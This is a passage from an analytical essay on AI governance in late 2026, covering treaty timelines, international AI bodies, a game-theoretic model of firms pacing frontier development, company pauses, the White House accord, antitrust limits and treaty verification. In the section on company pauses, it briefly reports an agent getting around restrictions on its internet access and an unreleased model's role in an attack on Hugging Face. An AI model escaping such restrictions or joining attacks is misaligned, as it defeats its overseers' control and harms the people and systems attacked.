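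Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines negotiated a treaty outside the Conference in 11 months. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The ban was still worthwhile because a country that gives up landmines spares its own civilians, whatever the great powers do. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would cover less than a fifth of the world's compute.

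### How long treaties take

Frontier models arrive much faster than treaties. Anthropic, for example, released versions of Claude Opus, then its largest model, in May, August and November 2025, about three months apart. The last column below shows how many three-month intervals fit into the time each treaty took.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Total | Three-month intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
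| Montreal Protocol | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 2.1 years | 8 |
| Landmine ban | Oct 1996 | Sep 1997 | Mar 1999 | 2.4 years | 10 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Aug 1965 | Jun 1968 | Mar 1970 | 4.6 years | 18 |
| Paris Agreement | Dec 2011 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 4.9 years | 20 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Apr 1995 | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 9.8 years | 39 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Dec 1973 | Apr 1982 | Nov 1994 | 20.9 years | 84 |
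| Council of Europe AI convention | Apr 2022 | May 2024 | Not by Sep 2026 | Over 4 years | Over 17 |

Ratification took up most of the Kyoto Protocol's timeline, while the Paris Agreement took four years to negotiate and 11 months to ratify. Ratification can be slow even between two friendly governments. In July 2025, Britain and Germany signed a friendship treaty that covers defence and AI, and it took effect 15 months later, according to Report's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026).

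Negotiators can save time by postponing the hardest issue. Governments opened talks on a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted a text in May 2025, but they left the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to an annex. The resolution in "The World and Japan" Database (2025) includes a request that countries bring the agreement and the annex into force together, so disagreement over the annex can still delay the whole treaty.

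A treaty can stay current as new models are released. A duty to test models before release, for example, covers future models too. A compute cap becomes outdated sooner, because developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

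### The AI bodies in December 2026

| Body | Members | Powers | Output so far | Next date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assesses evidence | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Full assessment, 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion | Co-chairs' summary, September 2026 | New York, 3–4 May 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the EU, US, UK, Canada and Japan | Legal duties once in force | Treaty text | Depends on ratifications |
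| Network of AI institutes | Ten founders, without China | Joint testing | Three rounds of joint tests by mid-2025 | Meets irregularly |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Voluntary declarations | Four summits since 2023 | Geneva, 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories, led by China | Training, shared standards | Founding agreement | Starts after three ratifications |

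None of these bodies can order a developer to do anything. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the UN panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. In its preliminary report, the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do had been doubling every few months, but Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* puts the panel's first full assessment in 2027. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel itself warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. It has since started publishing shorter briefs on single topics, which should help reduce the delay.

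The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on priority areas in time for a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

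The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the six with detailed legal duties, and by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that international lawyer Mujib Jimoh explains this by calling the convention "expressive hard law". A government gets credit for supporting it when it signs, but most of the burdens come only after ratification. The conference of its members, which would interpret the text and monitor compliance, can't begin work until the convention takes effect.

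Even then, the convention may not reach the companies that build frontier models. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. A country can apply the convention's duties to private firms or promise "other appropriate measures" instead. Ukraine chose the second option when it signed (Dutch Treaty Database).

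The network of AI institutes has less formal authority but more technical skill. The United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and six other governments founded it in November 2024. Their institutes test the same models, including in different languages and as AI agents, and compare the results. This is a first step toward the common test that regulators lack. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

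The AI summits have also moved away from catastrophic risks, which were the focus of the first summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but by then the agenda was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

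China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has moved fastest. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year after China proposed it (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). It had 38 founding members by the time China ratified the agreement in November (La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, 2026). China was the first country to ratify (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Vesti.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026), so WAICO should need at most one more ratification to start.

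The speed comes partly from how little the agreement requires. It covers only civilian AI, and WAICO's functions are to match suppliers with buyers, train people and coordinate standards. WAICO's decision rule is also permissive. Its council seeks consensus first and then votes by a two-thirds majority, with a quorum of two thirds of the members. If all 38 signatories ratified, 18 of them could carry a decision at a thinly attended meeting. The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) worries more about what would happen if only three countries ratified, since two of them would be enough for a meeting. He says that one vote could then decide, although this is true only if the other member abstains.

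### An agency like the nuclear one

All this falls far short of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and is the usual model for a stronger body. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that would inspect and audit AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. The halt MIRI proposed in 2025 would need something similar to check that nobody was breaking it.

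In September 2026, American and Chinese experts published proposals that are closer to nuclear arms control than to the IAEA. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both countries to forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one each side could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy. A shared definition would fix this weakness in Trump and Xi's loose promise to involve humans in military decisions. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

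Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the new dialogue between the two governments as an arms control negotiation, and says that agreed red lines on cyber operations and biosecurity are more than the next phase can deliver. An agency with inspectors would be even further off. But this judgement covers only the next few meetings. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953 and it opened in 1957, yet it got most of its inspection work only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Governments could likewise set up an AI agency to compare test results and train inspectors long before they agree on what it should inspect.

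A harder objection is that an AI agency built like the IAEA would leave out the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. The IAEA mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. MIRI's design includes both the United States and China, but it then needs China to accept intrusive checks. Counting chips and measuring electricity would reveal less about a model's weights than examining the model would, so China might find those checks easier to accept.

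Chatham House also doubts that the UN has the speed or technical capacity for this work, particularly after recent spending cuts. National institutes could test the models and an AI agency could check their methods, which would put most of the cost on countries that already have the staff. Countries without an institute would then have to rely on American or British results, and China is unlikely to rely on them unless it can repeat the tests.

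Even good inspectors would not settle what happens after a violation. The IAEA's 35-member board can decide by majority that a country has broken its obligations, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions. If an AI agency worked the same way and caught the United States or China cheating, that country could veto the sanctions. The agency could make the violation common knowledge, but other governments would have to decide for themselves how to respond.

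### Choosing the weakest forum

Countries that dislike one body's rules can join another. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the more than 40 existing AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines are fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested.

Suppose a government gains 3 units of benefit in reputation from joining any AI agreement, but loses 2 by obeying a strict one or 0.5 by obeying a loose one. If only the strict agreement exists, the government joins and is 1 unit better off. If the loose one exists too, the government leaves the strict one for it, because it would be 2.5 units better off there. The strict agreement's members could win the government back by offering an extra benefit worth more than 1.5 units, such as access to chips, or by relaxing the rules. A new agreement can therefore weaken an old one even if nobody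 intended it to.

There is little evidence yet that this has happened with AI. No G7 or EU country was among WAICO's first 29 signatories, as The Business Times' *Waico* notes, and Magliveras thinks its promoters are mainly interested in Asia and Africa. Most of these countries were unlikely to sign the European convention anyway. The risk is greater for countries that have not chosen yet, because joining WAICO requires only its council's approval, while new countries need the signatories' unanimous approval to join the European convention, according to LexBlog.

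Magliveras suggests that WAICO could also shape UN discussions, as its 38 signatories make up a fifth of the General Assembly. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave it some legitimacy by attending its launch, where he called it a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The two leading powers, the United States and China, have a separate channel in which no other country has a vote. They use different names for it, as the American text in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI.

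Having several forums can help when the main one is stuck. The nuclear test ban treaty would have failed in Geneva if Australia had not been able to take it to the UN General Assembly in New York. Overlap between forums does the most harm when joining a loose agreement lets a country avoid a strict one. Governments could prevent that by agreeing on minimum requirements for every forum, such as the same tests for dangerous capabilities. The international network of AI safety institutes is the obvious place to write those tests, but it would need to include China first.

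## How AI developers coordinate with one another

No treaty or international body limits how fast companies develop frontier AI, so for now any slowdown depends on the companies themselves and on national laws. Companies compete for customers and investors, but a big enough disaster could put all of them out of business, so even a firm that cares only about profit has some reason to slow down.

### Two firms and a safety level

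In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when that reason is strong enough. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than safety does. *D* is the more capable firm's capability minus the safety level.

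The hazard, or risk of disaster per year, depends on that distance:

λ(*D*) = 0 when *D* is zero or less, and λ₀ + φ(*D*) when *D* is above zero.

Here λ₀ is a jump in risk as soon as a firm passes the safety level, and φ(*D*) is any further risk that builds up beyond it. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because a model that is too capable for the available safeguards stays dangerous until they catch up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm was ahead. Until then, a firm with capability *A*₁ and a rival with capability *A*₂ earns

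exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), with α greater than β.

Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but both firms gain if they advance together.

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while a firm that is ahead may race a little further but then pauses until its rival or the safety level catches up. Firms that are tied race up to the safety level and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are already above the safety level, they wait for it to catch up, unless it is too far behind.

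Suppose that *g* = 0.5, α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, firms discount future profits at 20% a year, and the hazard is constant above the safety level. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. If only one firm paces, its profits shrink by 10% a year. Slowing down together therefore reduces each firm's annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, while slowing down alone reduces a firm's growth by 20 points. The table shows the value of each firm's future profits, in years of current profit, if both start at the safety level.

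| Risk of disaster per year | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 6.7 | 8.3 | Only racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 6.7 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

The two growth costs, 5% and 20%, separate the three regions. In general, they are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. When the hazard is below 5%, the firms would rather race even if they trusted each other completely. Between 5% and 20%, both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down if its rival never will. Above 20%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never stops racing, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing equally attractive.

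Faster safety work makes pacing easier because firms then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 2% and 8%, and a 10% risk is enough to rule out permanent racing. But if firms start too late, pacing may not be worthwhile. At a 10% risk, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up with them within about 2.3 years. Otherwise they keep racing, because a long pause would leave them exposed to the danger while their profits did not grow.

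A leader that tries slowing down may lose very little. In one of the paper's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival never slowed. The firm loses about 1.5% of the value it would have gotten from racing throughout. Outside the model, though, a leader would struggle to tell whether its slowdown was working, because even a rival that plans to slow down later races until it has caught up.

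The model leaves out several things that would make pacing harder. It has only two firms. With more developers, all of the leading ones would have to pace, since the hazard depends on whoever is furthest ahead. Both firms also know the exact safety level, whereas the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they didn't know the threshold for disaster. But the firms in the model care only about lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

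### When progress is hidden

So far, each firm could see its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag during which only the firm itself can see its new models. They assume that a model starts to earn profits and cause risk only when the firm deploys it.

A firm can then race in secret until the lag has passed. In the example, a year of undetected racing gives it a lead worth half a year of progress. Its rival starts racing once it finds out, but can't close the gap because both firms are then at full speed. While that race lasts, the cheater's profits are about 16% higher than they would be if the two were level. A longer lag increases this gain, so pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

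| Risk of disaster per year | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 8% | 16 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 15% | About 6 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

Lags of several months are realistic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The pattern in the table matters more than the exact limits, which mean little because the profit and risk figures are invented. Firms can tolerate long lags when they believe the danger is great, but a firm that thinks the danger only just justifies slowing down needs to see its rival's progress almost immediately.

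The assumption that undeployed models are harmless has been hard to defend since July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. If internal models are dangerous too, a developer that secretly breaks an agreement not to race puts itself at risk sooner, which should deter it somewhat. But it would also endanger its rivals before they knew about the breach.

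### Promises before the slowdown debate

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, and Amazon and Meta joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

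Anthropic had already made a similar promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

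Fudenberg and Koh's model offers some support for this change. If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other's pause does not reduce the hazard. But if every firm adopted Anthropic's new rule, none would pause while they were close together, which is when the pacing strategy requires them all to hold back. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The call to pace

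In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government, rather than their employers, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reviewed the signatories' case and were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the costs. They still supported preparing for it, because governments could not improvise the necessary rules in an emergency.

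Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development that summer, and because he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

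His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. In the lag model, though, evaluators could make later promises to slow down more credible, provided rivals learn what the evaluators find.

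OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so might prevent some misuse, but it would also widen the gap between what a company has and what its rivals can see, which would make pacing harder to sustain.

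Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. China's response is a problem for the plan even if every American company joins. Amodei hopes that pacing will provide "an extra year or two", but says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Slowing down for that long would use up the entire lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back.

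Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

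### Pauses, one company at a time

OpenAI was the first to stop some of its work. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

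These were temporary responses to particular failures. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models.

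According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued during the delay. Amodei said that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't make this shift, because *g* is fixed. If moving staff speeds up safety work, it makes pacing easier for every firm that can use the results.

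Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October, a month before the essay, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could get the company into serious legal trouble, which is the best independent reason to believe in the delay. The Tech Trenches post also notes that Anthropic went on releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

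| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Newer models released by late November | Company statements, public releases |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Due to last until January | Company essay, share prospectus |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Work has begun | Company essay |
| Anthropic's 14-day limit on using new models | Announced | Company essay |

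The 14-day limit is meant to slow the process by which AI improves itself. For two weeks after training a more capable model, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every three months, the voluntary rule would apply about 15% of the time and the proposed law between two thirds and nearly all of the time. The company could still use its previous model during the wait, and an outsider would find it hard to enforce the line between safety and capability research.

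Rivals have also considered testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies came close to an agreement, but not that they signed one. Such an agreement would give each company some direct knowledge of the other.

### "Believe" and "should"

The most prominent joint promise of 2026 was the White House's one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It describes four layers of control that companies should have: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

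The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which leaves plenty of room to do less. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US government negotiator, who worked on binding security agreements with companies, objects that nobody can show that a company has broken a promise phrased this way. The companies use "will" only near the end, where they say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

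This criticism is mostly right, but the text contains one stronger phrase. It adds that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That makes it harder for a company to claim later that it had only expressed an opinion, though it still creates no penalty.

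Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI, provided that its controls work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

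The accord's membership is also incomplete. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign. No Chinese company took part.

The promises became more definite on 3 December, when the companies met officials to discuss how to carry them out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor on time, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

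### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

In most industries, competitors cannot legally agree to produce less. The main American law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. A company may slow down on its own, even after seeing a rival do so, but it may not agree with the rival that both will slow down.

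Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 an American engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not make its own exceptions. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety could expect the same answer.

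Within days of Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of AI development would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress hurts people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

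The public statements alone look like weak evidence of an illegal agreement. The companies endorsed a general idea, and two of them promised to admit evaluators, but none named a speed or a date. The suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because the companies' lawyers will now advise them to say less to each other about their plans.

That advice would conflict with the lag result, which implies that firms can sustain pacing more easily when they see each other's progress early. Price-fixing cartels also work better when members can see what the others are doing, which is why courts are suspicious when competitors exchange plans. It would be legally safer for independent evaluators to publish the same facts for everyone than for laboratories to share them in private calls. Companies are also free to lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. Trump's signature on the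 accord does not exempt them from the Sherman Act, though Congress could pass a law that does.

### Who gains from a slower race

Many critics see pacing as a way for successful companies to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established firms could afford to comply with the new rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition encourages recklessness. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and he doesn't think a company in that position should help decide the pace.

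The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight. The debate about AI is public, and voters are already wary of the industry. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic is following the usual method, but the rules it wants could still favour the company.

Whether rules that slow AI development protect the leading company depends on how they work. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, so the leader loses its lead. A freeze on everyone at current levels would make the lead permanent. Amodei prefers a rule that would forbid companies to train or deploy models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. This rule would restrict the leader first, which is an argument for it. But every company would have to pay for audits and evaluators, and those costs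 would burden small companies more unless the law exempted them.

Another objection is that Anthropic helped to create the race it wants to slow. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, partly because the companies compete for the same recruits. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to the front to set an example also makes its rivals race harder. Both effects probably exist, and nobody has measured which is larger.

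### When promises become duties

By November both leading companies were asking for more than voluntary restraint. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. He wants developers to assess risks before each major training run and regulators to have the power to ban dangerous models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed limiting how far AI may surpass humans and loosening the limits as safety methods improve. They did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

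OpenAI also offered perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as a measure of capability. A shared measure would help companies see who was pacing, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently.

Some binding rules already exist. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

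American states have made some voluntary practices mandatory. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That is tiny for a company such as Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public. Illinois has passed a law on independent audits that goes further than the accord, because companies there would not be free to skip them.

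These laws make it riskier to break a safety promise, but none of them limits how fast developers can advance AI. The EU's duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and a developer can use a more capable model internally before releasing it. Two bills in Congress would give the US government more information about this internal use. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover models that a company has never released.

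## Checking that promises are kept

The two bills before Congress would let the US government, but not China, see more of what American developers do with unreleased models. China has little reason to trust the US government's assurances that American companies are holding back. Rivals that don't trust each other have to check for themselves, and how thoroughly they need to check depends on how much a cheater could gain.

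### How good the checks have to be

Suppose a state that cheats gains G if nobody catches it in time and loses L if somebody does, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, cheating brings (1 − *q*)G − *q*L on average. Cheating doesn't pay when

*q* ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose a party gains G = 4 from an undetected violation and loses L = 12 if caught. Checks that catch one violation in four are then good enough to deter it, because 4/(4 + 12) is 25%. If G rises to 36 and L stays at 12, the checks have to catch three in four (36/48). The other parties could bring the requirement back to 25% by raising L to 108, but they may have no penalty that large.

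An AI agreement could therefore become harder to verify even if its text doesn't change. As AGI gets closer, a secret lead becomes more valuable, so G rises and checks that used to be adequate are no longer enough.

Long violations are easier to catch. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing an illegal training run in any one month, they have a 47% chance of noticing it within six months. That is enough when G = 4 but not when G = 36. They would need a 21% chance each month to reach 75% in six months. If developers learned to finish the same run in three months, the inspectors would need a 37% chance each month.

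### What the inspector wants

Whoever has to pay for inspections may prefer not to. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as the inspection game. In the version below, the first number is the state's payoff and the second is the inspector's. A check lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always catches a violation, while a missed violation lowers it by 50.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
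| --- | --- | --- |
| **State complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **State cheats** | −12, −1 | 4, −50 |

No cell in this table is a Nash equilibrium. If the state always complied, the inspector would save money by not checking. The state would then cheat, the inspector would start checking again, and the state would go back to complying. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The inspector checks 25% of the time, which leaves the state indifferent between complying and cheating. The state cheats just often enough to leave the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking. If it cheats with probability *p*, not checking costs the inspector 50*p* on average and checking costs 1, so *p* is 1/50, or 2%.

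The rate of cheating is thus the cost of a check divided by the damage from a missed violation. If a check costs 5 instead of 1, the state cheats 10% of the time instead of 2%. Cheaper inspections reduce cheating in this game, while a harsher penalty only reduces how often the inspector checks. If L doubles to 24, the inspector checks just 14% of the time, and the state still cheats 2% of the time.

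The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better by committing in advance to how often it will check. If it promises to check 26% of the time and the state believes it, the state no longer gains by cheating, so it complies. The inspector will then be tempted to skip the checks, which is a good reason to write the number of inspections into a treaty.

Real checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the state cheats 2% of the time, a check catches 90% of violations, and 5% of checks on an honest state raise a false alarm. Only about 27% of alarms would be real. A government that treated every alarm as proof would usually accuse a partner that had kept its word, so inspectors need a way to follow up before anyone retaliates.

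### Plutonium and missiles

Nuclear inspectors have worked on these problems for decades. A country under IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear sites and how much uranium and plutonium each one holds. Inspectors audit these declarations by checking that the opening stock, plus what came in and minus what went out, equals what they find. They weigh and sample the material, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times.

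The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly what a state needs for one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's traditional goal is to detect within a month if that much separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

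Accounting becomes less reliable as the quantities grow. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error there would amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also have to watch the process.

Accounting also cannot find what a state never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme, partly at the site that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more of their activities and let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples.

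Missiles are easier to count. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their launchers in 1972 because satellites could photograph the silos, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Verification went further under a 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. For 13 years, inspectors from each country lived beside a missile plant in the other and checked what came out of the gate.

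The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Covers hid the warheads' design but let inspectors count how many a missile carried. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, even though the methods still worked.

### Finding the chips

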